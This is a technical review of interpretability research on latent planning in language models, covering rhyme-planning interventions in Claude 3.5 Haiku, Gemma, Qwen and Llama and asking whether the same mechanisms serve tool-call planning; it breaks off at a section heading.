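# Do language models reuse their lookahead on text when they plan tool calls and code?

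## Lookahead in language models and what a tool call adds

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the network again. This procedure doesn't require a model to choose a word before reaching it, but some models do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, completes rhyming couplets. They found candidate rhymes active inside the model before it began the second line.

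Lookahead means using information about something that comes later in a text before reaching it. When a language model writes rhyming verse, it can look ahead to a word that it will write itself. Language models now also call tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result comes back as text for the model to read. To look ahead to that result, the model has to anticipate something it will not write. Whether it does this with the same mechanism it uses for rhymes is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as the same mechanism.

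### Reading a transformer from the inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token position, the network keeps a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes this stream as a shared communication channel that every component reads from and adds its output to. Because these outputs are summed, a component in an early layer can directly affect any later layer.

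The components are of two kinds. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block transforms the information at a single position. An attention head moves information between positions by giving each earlier token a weight and copying information from the heavily weighted ones into the current position. Heads are important for lookahead because, apart from the written tokens, they are the only way for what the network computes at one position to reach a later one.

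Single neurons in an MLP tend to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers break the activations down into features, directions that each stand for one recognizable concept. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs the activations at one place in the model through a very wide layer in which almost every entry is zero. A transcoder works the same way but predicts an MLP block's output from its input. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders with 163,840 entries each on the Qwen-3 family of open models. To label an entry, a person looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely.

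A circuit is the small set of components or features, with the connections between them, that produces a given behavior. Lindsey and colleagues trace circuits in an approximate copy of the model, in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. A traced circuit is therefore a hypothesis, which they test by intervening on the original model. The method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

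A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the second rhyme of a couplet from the residual stream at the line break. As a control, they also trained probes on ordinary text, where a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

Probes only read activations, while other methods change them and measure the effect on the output. To steer a model, researchers add a chosen vector to its residual stream. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) computes this vector by averaging the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme one way, subtracting the average for lines that rhyme another way, and multiplying the difference by 1.5. The vector is then added at a single token. Activation patching copies activations from one run into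 another. If copying the line-break activations from a poem rhyming on "night" into a different poem changes the second poem's rhyme, those activations have a causal effect on the rhyme. Ablation is a blunter method in which researchers set a component's output to zero and see what the model can no longer do.

### Planning for a word not yet written

Take the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". The model writes "an" before "accountant", yet "an" is correct only because the noun begins with a vowel. A model that picks the article for that reason must already hold some representation of the noun. Hanna and Ameisen use sentences like this one to study latent planning, which takes place in the activations and never appears as text. Their definition requires a representation of the later word or concept that meets two conditions:

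- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce that word at some point beyond the very next token.
- **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write a context that fits the word, in this case "an" where it would otherwise have written "a".

Their example of a case that falls short is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" by the time it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the representation doesn't affect the word in between, because "is" would have come next whatever the capital was called.

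Much of the earlier work used a weaker test, taking it as a sign of planning if a probe could decode a future token from present activations. Hanna and Ameisen counter with the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model does no planning.

They also tested this on a realistic case, repeating the set-up of an earlier probing study. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story, asked for a second sentence introducing an animal, and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which animal would appear. On Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, at every layer but the first. Then they patched that position, at all layers, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different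 animal. The output switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the animal did not change. This shows that a probe can score fairly well by reading information the model barely uses. It does not prove that planning was absent, because a plan spread over several positions could survive a patch at one of them.

Ma and Rui distinguish between a "planning-compatible representation", from which a probe can decode the coming rhyme unusually well, and a "causally active planning site", where swapping the activations redirects the rhyme. They explain that the first can occur without the second if an attention head at the line break attends strongly to the rhyme word, because the state there will then contain rhyme information whether or not any later computation uses it. In most of the models they tested, patching the line break had almost no effect.

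Definitions of planning differ in what they require of the words leading up to the planned one. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as planning if it promotes a future token and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the future token from the output. If a feature acts only just before the word appears, they call it improvisation, meaning that the model chose the word when it had to write it. Their test requires the words in between to change, but not that they make the future token more likely. Maar and colleagues do require this, and they check it by cutting off the last word of a generated line, hiding the line before it and having the model fill the gap again. Their standard is more convincing because, for many features, a strong enough intervention will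 disrupt the sentence in some way.

Maar and colleagues also distinguish implicit planning, which happens in hidden activations, from explicit planning, which appears in the model's output. The distinction matters for tool use because models that use tools often write out their reasoning before they act. A written plan is ordinary text by the time the model acts on it, so it provides little evidence about whether the model also uses hidden lookahead of the kind found in verse.

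### Call, result, effect

A tool call is text that a model writes and outside software executes, such as a function name with arguments. The software returns a tool result, which the model reads as part of its input. Suppose a user asks a model to delete an old log file, and the model writes the Unix command `rm old.log`. The model could look ahead to the text of the call, the tool result, or the effect on the system. It writes only the first of these itself. A successful `rm` returns no output, but its effect is that the file is gone and any program that needed it will now fail.

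Lookahead toward the text of a tool call is the closest parallel to lookahead toward a rhyme, and there is behavioral evidence for it. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on making tool-using models faster, compares the call the open model Qwen3-32B writes when forced to do so immediately after its first token with the call it makes when allowed to reason first. The tool's name matched in 74.6% to 99.6% of cases across five benchmarks. The exact arguments matched far less often, in as few as 7.6% of cases on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, though that figure rose to 61.0% after 80% of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. So the choice of tool was usually available early, while the arguments developed during the reasoning. The experiment does not show that an early representation caused the later call, and matching the name takes little foresight when a model has few tools to choose from.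 There is more causal evidence on whether a model makes a call at all, which *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) finds is governed by a direction in the residual stream.

The result of a tool call comes from outside the model. *tok* (2026), a paper on a text notation for business-process diagrams, describes the feedback that tools return as a design choice of the environment. The same call can therefore return different results depending on who built the tool and whether it is working. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), each step of a plan consists of a tool, its arguments and a reason for using it. In 300 of its tasks, the benchmark replaces the return value of a critical tool with an error and tests whether the model turns to an alternative.

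The result a tool returns can also differ from the call's actual effect. A tool may report success when the user's goal remains unmet, or return nothing after doing exactly what the user wanted. In the main trials of *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models worked on 24 tasks, such as writing a file or setting a reminder, with up to six steps for each. A task counted as solved only if the environment ended in the required state, regardless of what the model had written.

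The two conditions for planning need restating before they can apply to the results and effects of tool calls. A representation of "accountant" can cause a model to write that word, but before a tool has run, a representation of its result can at most cause the model to make a call that brings the result about. For results and effects, then, forward planning has to work through backward planning, because the model controls only the steps. Detection is also harder, because Nainani and colleagues find candidate features by the tokens those features promote, and a representation amounting to "this search will come back empty" might not promote any particular token.

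Suppose a model copies `old.log` to a backup folder before deleting it. It may do so because it represents the coming loss of the file, much as a model may write "an" because it anticipates "accountant". But copying before deleting is a familiar sequence in scripts, so the model could equally have learned the sequence without representing the loss, like writing "is" before "Austin" in the Texas example. Only an intervention on a representation of the outcome would distinguish these two explanations.

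Much of the engineering work on planning in agents does not address lookahead toward tool results. *Lookahead-R* (2026) points out that well-known search methods for language agents simulate steps of written reasoning but do not model what will happen when a tool runs. It adds a dedicated model that predicts whether a call will succeed, how long it will take and how useful it will be. This is lookahead toward results in the full sense, but engineers added that model for this purpose, so it is not evidence of what language models learn from ordinary training.

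### What would count as the same machinery

Two tasks can be alike on the inside in several respects, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Lookahead on text and planning for tool calls can share a representation of the target. In the poetry experiments of Lindsey and colleagues, the feature for the planned word "green" is active on that word in a variety of contexts, including misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen also found that their planning features represent the word in general, not only when the model is planning. A shared representation is therefore weak evidence of reuse. A "rabbit" feature would be active in a model planning to end a line with "rabbit", in one about to search a veterinary database for rabbit vaccines, and in one merely reading about rabbits.

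Two tasks can share a route, meaning the heads or features that carry the representation to the point where the model makes its choice. In the classic example, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early open model: naming the person who receives something in a sentence with two names, and naming the color of one object in a list. The tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important attention heads (78%).

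Lookahead on text and planning of tool calls can also share a computation, such as working back from the target to the steps that lead to it. Using the same parts of the model does not guarantee that they do. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models identical facts about which arrows connect three points, A, B and C, and changed only the question. One question was whether a path runs from A through B to C, and the other was whether an arrow leads directly from A to C. In one small model, slightly changing the same attention head affected a later head more than twice as much under the second question. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also cautions that a head used for several tasks may produce quite different outputs in each.

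The reverse also happens. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model keeps track of objects in boxes. It compared objects that a text describes as already in a box with objects that the text says someone then put there. The heads that tie an object to its box were largely different in the two cases, but they did much the same job when patched from one case into the other.

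Overlap counts are hard to interpret because a circuit depends on the method used to find it and on the size of the parts it is built from. Li and Subramani extracted circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. Removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task nearly as much as removing the task's own circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. With the first method, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the two methods were applied to the same task, their circuits overlapped by only 0.23. Most of the overlap between tasks came from MLP blocks, large units that seem to take part in nearly every task, whereas Merullo and colleagues had counted only heads. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task, but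 hardly any of the neurons recurred from one example of the task to the next.

Interventions provide much better evidence of reuse. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the color task to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads shifted as expected from the name-task circuit. Lindsey and colleagues found reuse in the strict sense in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one feature has the same causal role in two very different tasks. The feature handles adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was active in the sum 36 + 59 and also where the model was about to write the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When they replaced it in the citation with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998.

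There are two competing hypotheses about how language models look ahead. One is that a model has a single general mechanism, in which some set of heads and features takes a representation of any kind of target and adjusts the intervening steps to lead to it. The other is that a model learns a separate mechanism for each task in which looking ahead improved its predictions during training. Hanna and Ameisen lean toward the second and describe "piecemeal planning abilities", which depend on the size of the model and on how common, complex and important for the training objective each task is. They do find a recurring pattern, in which features for the planned word activate others that adjust the context, but a network can implement the same pattern with different heads and features for different tasks.

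If models use a general lookahead mechanism, damaging the parts that steer a line of verse toward its rhyme should also impair their ability to choose a tool call for its result, which should survive if the mechanisms are separate. The mechanisms could also partly overlap. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) found partial overlap in a simpler behavior, repeating material from the prompt. Searches on different kinds of prompt returned different sets of attention heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a common core that worked across all the kinds of prompt.

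## Intervention experiments on rhyming verse

Before researchers can look for the verse mechanism in tool use, they need to know where it is and what it does in at least one model. Six papers since March 2025 report interventions on models writing couplets, and much of the apparent conflict among them comes from comparing results for different tokens or different models. Lindsey and colleagues found planning at the line break in one closed model. Maar and colleagues reported planning in all 23 open models they tried, while Ma and Rui found that only one of the 14 models they tried used the rhyme information at its line break.

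### Claude 3.5 Haiku and the "grab it" couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to select "rabbit" only at the end of the line.

They started from the output "rabbit" and traced back through the features that had raised its probability. Several important ones were active on the newline, the token for the line break before the second line. The traced circuit runs as follows:

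1. At the word "it", features for the sound of the line's ending activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. These activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline.
3. The "rabbit" feature activates "say rabbit" features at the token just before the rhyme, and those make the model write the word.

Interventions on the original model supported this. Suppressing the candidate words or the rhyme features at the newline, or injecting others, strongly changed the probabilities for the last word of the line. The researchers then repeated one intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. It had an effect only at the newline. The candidate features were active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere could have had little effect. The injection is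 more informative because it could have had an effect at any token.

The planned word also affected the words before it, so the results meet both conditions for planning. When the researchers traced the circuit for "like", in the middle of the line, they found that the same "rabbit" features promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" produced a different transition that suited "habit". When they let the model rewrite the whole line under each intervention, it wrote a different sentence that ended with the new word.

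To see whether this held beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. One of their listed successes ends in "hare", so the feature may sometimes represent the animal more than the word.

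The 70% figure measures how often the model writes toward a word that the researchers inserted. The evidence on how often it plans without intervention is weaker. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether their transcoder had missed the features in the other half or the model had not planned. The detailed circuit comes from a single couplet, and Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on it.

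### Steering at the end of the first line

Maar and colleagues used steering vectors instead of transcoders because they wanted a test that took little enough compute to run on many models. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and had another language model write 105 first lines for each family. They computed the vectors from 85 of these lines and tested them on the other 20, sampling 50 second lines for each of those. The 23 models came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. For each model, they searched for the layer where steering worked best.

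The forward metric is the share of steered second lines that end in the target rhyme family. The baseline is how often the same model rhymes correctly without steering. If the two rates are close, steering has redirected the rhyme about as well as a different first line would have.

In the backward metric, called regeneration, the model refills the last word of its second line with the first line hidden. If it completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with an "-ick" word more often than chance, the rest of the line must favor that rhyme. Chance is the average rate at which the other rhyme families appear. The same test applies to steered lines, where the regenerated word should belong to the new rhyme family.

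Steering on the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Except in the models that rhymed worst, the rhyming rate under steering was comparable to the normal rate. Regeneration was also above chance in every model, and about as high for steered lines as for unsteered ones. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the original line from the third word on.

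Changing the rhyme by steering on the last word of the first line is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. At that token the model has just read the word it must rhyme with, so steering the activations from "-ing" toward "-ight" is close to giving it a different first line. A model that chose each rhyme only on reaching the end of the second line would also switch, because it would be matching the new sound. For most of the 23 models, then, the evidence for planning depends on regeneration.

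The regeneration test can also give a positive result when the model did not plan the rhyme in advance. A model that settles on "night" only after writing "lost in" will still produce "lost in the night", which the test will count as a line leading to its rhyme. Subject matter can have a similar effect. A first line about darkness tends to bring on a second line about stars, which tends to end in "bright" or "light" with or without a plan. This objection applies less to steered lines, because they follow a first line written for another rhyme. But a vector averaged over lines ending in "night" and "light" may carry some of their subject as well as their sound.

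The newline is a better test of early planning because it contains no word to rhyme with. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions. It was slightly less effective than steering on the last word but gave similar values on the planning metrics. Maar and colleagues suggest that it was less effective because later tokens also get information directly from the unsteered last word.

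The researchers also looked for the parts of Gemma 2 9B that carry the plan into the second line. They steered at the newline in layer 27 and examined the points in the middle of the second line where this had changed the next-word probabilities most. Head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31 stood out. Throughout the second line, both attend only to the last word of the first line and the newline after it. These heads affect the output only at certain points, usually toward the end of the line.

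To measure that effect, the researchers ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from the steered run. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model had written "And stood for years, enduring" and would have continued with "every trick". Steering toward "-ain" made it favor "sun and rain". The researchers subtracted the model's raw score (logit) for "every" from its logit for "sun". The difference was -2.6 without steering, 5.48 with it, and 4.61 with only the two heads altered. The heads therefore accounted for (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89%, of the change. In three other couplets, they accounted for 59%, 66% and 93%. MLP blocks in layers 30 to 39 then turned the copied information into predictions of particular words.

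Four couplets is a small sample, but the words in question come before the rhyme, so these two heads help carry out backward planning. Few other experiments have traced backward planning to particular parts of an open model.

### Qwen-3 models look back for the rhyme

After finding planning one word ahead in sentences like the "accountant" one, Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had Qwen-3 models of 0.6B to 14B parameters complete the couplets. The largest model rhymed correctly in about 60% of cases, or about 80% counting matching vowels as rhymes.

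The circuit traced in the larger models differs from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14B model begins its second line with little sign of a plan. Partway through, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" are active. Similar sound features then appear in the second line and stay active until the model writes "laid".

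To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by -3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The researchers count this as forward planning. But the objection to steering on the last word applies here too, because a model that retrieves its rhyme only when it needs it would also retrieve the altered one.

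The intervention also changed the middle of the line. To test whether the new words led to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then had the model finish each while steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changes to the middle of the line had not made it more likely.

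Maar and colleagues found backward planning in Qwen3 models, and their test differs enough from Hanna and Ameisen's to explain this result. Maar and colleagues hide the first line and turn steering off, so only the wording of the second line can indicate a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep both the first line and the steering, so the model already has a strong cue to the new rhyme and the wording adds less. Hanna and Ameisen's test can therefore miss a weak effect that regeneration would catch. It is also stricter, because wording that is merely compatible with a rhyme is not enough to pass.

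The larger Qwen-3 models showed signs of planning over short distances. In a small minority of couplets, a "say X" feature for the rhyme word was active before they reached that word, often where the rhyme needed some preparation, as in "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used similar features to steer the models on 100 passages from simple children's stories. The models often wrote the target word, and the larger ones sometimes built a whole phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". The effect depended on how strongly the models were steered, and the researchers call these features candidates for an emerging mechanism. Planning two or three words ahead would also be enough to lift regeneration above chance.

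### One model that hands the rhyme to the line break

Ma and Rui compared the information a probe can decode at the newline with the information the model uses there. They tested six Qwen3 models, four Gemma 3 models and four Llama 3 models, with 0.6B to 70B parameters. Using 1,200 couplets written by a language model, they measured how much better a probe predicted the rhyme from the newline than from the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3 the gap grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8B and clearly positive in the largest models. The probe results alone would suggest that planning at the line break emerges as models get larger in all three families.

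Ma and Rui got a different result with patching. They used five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". Each prompt also included the first few words of the second line. They copied activations from one prompt in a pair into the other and counted how often the completed line rhymed with the word from the prompt they copied from. The table gives the share of 100 completions that switched to that rhyme when Ma and Rui patched all layers at a single token.

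| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which patching the newline had a clear effect. Patching one layer at a time showed that in the early layers of this 62-layer model, patching the last word changes the rhyme, while patching the newline does not. Around layer 30, the last word's effect drops sharply and the newline's effect rises, reaching 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. By then the model has copied the rhyme information to the newline, and later computation mainly uses that copy. The 63% estimate is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%.

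To find what does the copying, the researchers replaced the outputs of individual attention heads. No single replacement had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the newline to the last word. Three heads gave that word at least 95% of their attention. Patching the top three together had almost no effect, but patching the top five switched the rhyme in 46% of completions.

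That patch copies everything in the five heads' outputs, so the researchers also used a stricter version that isolates the route from the last word through the heads to the newline. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's activations replaced and recorded each head's output at the newline. They then inserted those recorded outputs into a second run and changed nothing else. The rhyme switched in 57% of completions, 90% of the rate achieved by replacing the entire newline state. Randomly chosen heads, heads that attend to the comma, and the MLP blocks had no effect.

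The five heads are 4 and 5 in layer 30 and 14, 15 and 29 in layer 28. The experiment was small. The 90% is a ratio of two rates measured on the same five pairs, and its interval extends past 100%. Using five heads also happened to give the highest rate, although sets of up to nine stayed at 44% or above. Other heads might matter for a different group of first lines.

Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed, so their result establishes forward planning but not whether the newline also shapes the words between it and the rhyme. Maar and colleagues provide evidence on this question for the same model, Gemma 3 27B. When they steered the model at the newline, its lines scored about as well on their planning metrics as when they steered on the last word.

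### The claimed replication in small models

Working outside Anthropic, Jacopin (April 2026) made an early claim of "independent verification" of the Claude 3.5 Haiku result in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Prolepsis is his term for early commitment to an answer that no later layer corrects. He used open cross-layer transcoders, which resemble the transcoders described earlier except that a feature can write to all later layers.

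One of his prompts was a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed features for the "-out" sound and injected one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million at nearly every position, but jumped to 0.457 at the last token. The plot looks much like the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a single spike and a flat line elsewhere.

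However, the spike in the small models was at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku it was at the newline, with the whole line still to write. A model that selects each rhyme only when it reaches it would produce the pattern seen in the small models. Jacopin corrected the claim in a July 2026 note, writing that only the existence of a single effective position replicates and that the newline is "causally inert" in these models. The paper's introduction still contains the phrase about independent verification, which could easily mislead readers who skip the note.

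In September, Jacopin (2026) reported the later experiments in *Planning or Improvisation?*, which covers four open models of 0.6B to 2.6B parameters. In these models, almost any injected feature has its greatest effect at the final token. This was true of all ten randomly chosen features tested on Gemma 2 2B, though their effects were tiny compared with the real rhyme feature's. The position of the spike is therefore weak evidence of when the model settles on a rhyme.

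The prompts in those tests left the model only one word to write, so it had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the end of the third line, steered at the newline, and let three of the models write the whole fourth line. On Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, as in "Around the town, she went about", which still ends with the original "about". On Llama 3.2 1B, the injected word came first in 470 of 540 samples, and on Qwen3-0.6B it hardly ever appeared.

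His original measure of success counted any line that ended in the new rhyme family. On Gemma 2 2B, steering raised that count from 21 to 38 out of 720, but the count included lines that repeated the injected word. When he excluded every line containing that word, the count fell from 17 without steering to 0 with it. Other steering studies could make the same mistake if they count repeating the injected word as a success.

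These results depend on finding the right features, and Jacopin acknowledges that he could have missed a plan that takes some other form. He therefore also ran a patching experiment that doesn't require identifying features. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, replaced the newline's state at every layer with the state from the other poem, and had the model write the fourth line. The rhyme switched to the other poem's rhyme family in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

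The newline states differed between the two poems, so some trace of the last word was present, but the model did not use it for the rhyme. This experiment covers only Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines on prompts of this form, too few to show a change, and the two Qwen3 models were not included.

### Where the papers disagree

The difference in methods may explain the conflict. If adding a steering vector at a position changes the rhyme to match, later layers can read a rhyme from that position, whether or not they normally do. The activations that steering produces may be unlike any the model reaches by itself. Patching is closer to a test of what the model relies on, because it inserts a state that the model produced itself, at its natural strength, and leaves everything else unchanged.

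Steering and patching do differ, but the difference doesn't settle much here, because Ma and Rui ran both on the largest model in each family. They built their steering vectors using the method of Maar and colleagues. At the newline, both steering and patching worked in Gemma-3-27B and had no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. In Gemma-3-27B, steering was stronger, redirecting 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40, while patching peaked at 63%.

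Patching can also understate the newline's role. A patch there leaves the real last word in place, and a model that can read the rhyme from either token may use that word instead. Patching can overstate a role too, since Ma and Rui concede that information might influence the output when someone inserts it but play no part in a normal run.

The disagreement comes mainly from the choice of token. Both teams found that intervening on the last word works in nearly every model that can rhyme, and that intervening on the newline works in Gemma 3 27B but has little or no effect in the Qwen3 and Llama models. Maar and colleagues treat the last-word result as evidence of a planned rhyme, while Ma and Rui think the model is continuing to use the word it has to rhyme with. Based on steering and patching alone, Ma and Rui's description is safer, because both interventions alter the word that sets the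 rhyme. Regeneration adds some evidence that models other than Gemma 3 27B also plan, probably over a few words.

Size accounts for part of the remaining variation. Gemma 2 9B uses the newline, at least under steering, while Gemma 2 2B doesn't, and Gemma-3-27B uses it while Gemma-3-12B doesn't. Within a family, a model may need to be large enough to use the newline, but size alone isn't sufficient, since Llama-3.1-70B, the largest open model in any of these experiments, takes the rhyme from the last word throughout. Ma and Rui leave open what in Gemma's architecture or training makes the difference.

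The way researchers find features also affects how to interpret their results, especially Jacopin's. Lindsey and colleagues traced backward from a word the model had written to find the features that contributed to it, including those at the newline. Jacopin had no tool available for tracing circuits this way with the transcoders he used, so he searched for features whose output points toward a rhyming word. Such features push the model to say the word immediately. When he injected them at the newline, the model put the word at the start of the line in 703 of 720 samples. His steering results are therefore weak evidence against a plan at the newline, and most of the evidence against one comes from the patching result.

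Jacopin's criticism of the open-model steering work is less convincing. He repeated the steering on three of the 23 models and found that the length of the steering vector varied more than tenfold between them. The same multiplier therefore changes each model's activations by a very different amount, which is a fair reason for caution when comparing models. He also found that steering reduced rhyming in Llama 3.2 3B and increased it in Gemma 2 2B. But he steered four-fifths of the way up the network in every model, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer in each model and found that steering on the last word usually works in the lower layers.

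### Models with a mechanism to look for

Gemma-3-27B is the best candidate for testing whether other behaviors reuse the lookahead found in rhyming. Its weights are public, two teams have independently changed its rhymes by intervening at the newline, and one of them has named five attention heads that bring the rhyme information there. An experiment could feasibly damage those heads and measure the effect on another behavior. Anyone who tries this should first confirm on more than five pairs of prompts that these are the right heads.

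The five heads in Gemma-3-27B carry the rhyme to the newline before the second line starts. In Gemma 2 9B, two heads instead collect it from the first line while the model is writing the second, and use it to choose words. This makes them the closer match to backward planning, the part that matters most for tool results. The evidence for these two heads comes from four couplets and a steered model, and neither Ma and Rui nor Jacopin patched the newline in Gemma 2 9B. Maar and colleagues do report that the two heads contribute little when the model answers questions.

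The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku has been described in the most detail and is the clearest case of a planned word shaping a sentence, but only Anthropic can test it further. The Qwen-3 circuit is also well described, but it works late in a line, retrieving a sound from the previous line. Searching for the same circuit in tool use would therefore mostly find attention heads that look things up in the prompt.

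Even in Gemma-3-27B, the five heads copy information from a word already in the text. Before a tool runs, the prompt contains no such word for its result. Ma and Rui say that the handoff may be a general part of planning or may concern only the sounds of words. Searching through features also works only if the transcoder has features for the target. Jacopin scanned 2.5 million features in a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B and found dedicated ones for individual rhyme words. The same scan returned 1,883 hits for code, but all were false positives.

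## Circuit comparisons across planning tasks

If a model has one general mechanism for looking ahead, it should use the same components to look ahead in verse and in other tasks. The best evidence comes from studies of more than one planning task in the same model. Hanna and Ameisen examined grammatical agreement and couplets in Qwen-3. Maar and colleagues compared couplets with question answering, and Nainani and colleagues compared a couplet with Python code. All of them found differences between tasks, but the tasks also differed in ways that would make a shared mechanism hard to detect.

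### Agreement with a word still to come

Hanna and Ameisen built three sets of sentences in which a short word must agree with a later one. They also ran a small test in Chinese, where a measure word must come between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In the table, recall for a word is how often the model wrote it when the sentence needed it.

| Task | Example | Performance | Effect of changing the planned word's features |
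|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" | Recall of "an" above 0.8 at 14B | Strong for "an", almost none for "a" |
| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1" | Perfect recall of "is" from 8B | Strong for "is", almost none for "are" |
| el/la (Spanish) | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es el pulpo" | Recall of "la" never above 0.6 | Very little |
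| Measure words (Chinese) | "She heard singing from in the cage. Inside she saw a [measure word] bird" | Not scored as a test | Measure word switched as intended in 20% to 52% of cases, rising with model size |

The two smallest models, with 0.6B and 1.7B parameters, wrote "a" in every sentence. They also failed to write "is" where it was needed, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". When the researchers supplied the verb, these models gave the right number, so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb.

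To test whether larger models do use the later word, the researchers looked for planning features at the last word of the prompt. A feature counted if it promoted the planned word or if that word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero in sentences the model had completed correctly and multiplied them by five in sentences it had got wrong. Zeroing made "an" less likely and boosting made it much more likely, while boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The results for "a" barely changed, probably because a model writes "a" by default and needs the planned noun only to switch to "an".

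Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often fail at the task. On sentences that need "an", these models have far fewer planning features active when they fail than when they succeed. So they seem to have the connection from noun to article but don't reliably activate the noun in time to use it.

A feature for "accountant" might favor "an" only because its output points toward that token. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features again while holding every other feature fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped, so most of the original effect depends on later features that promote a particular article. The example "is 1 dog left" also doesn't fit another possible explanation, that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word.

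### One pattern with different wiring

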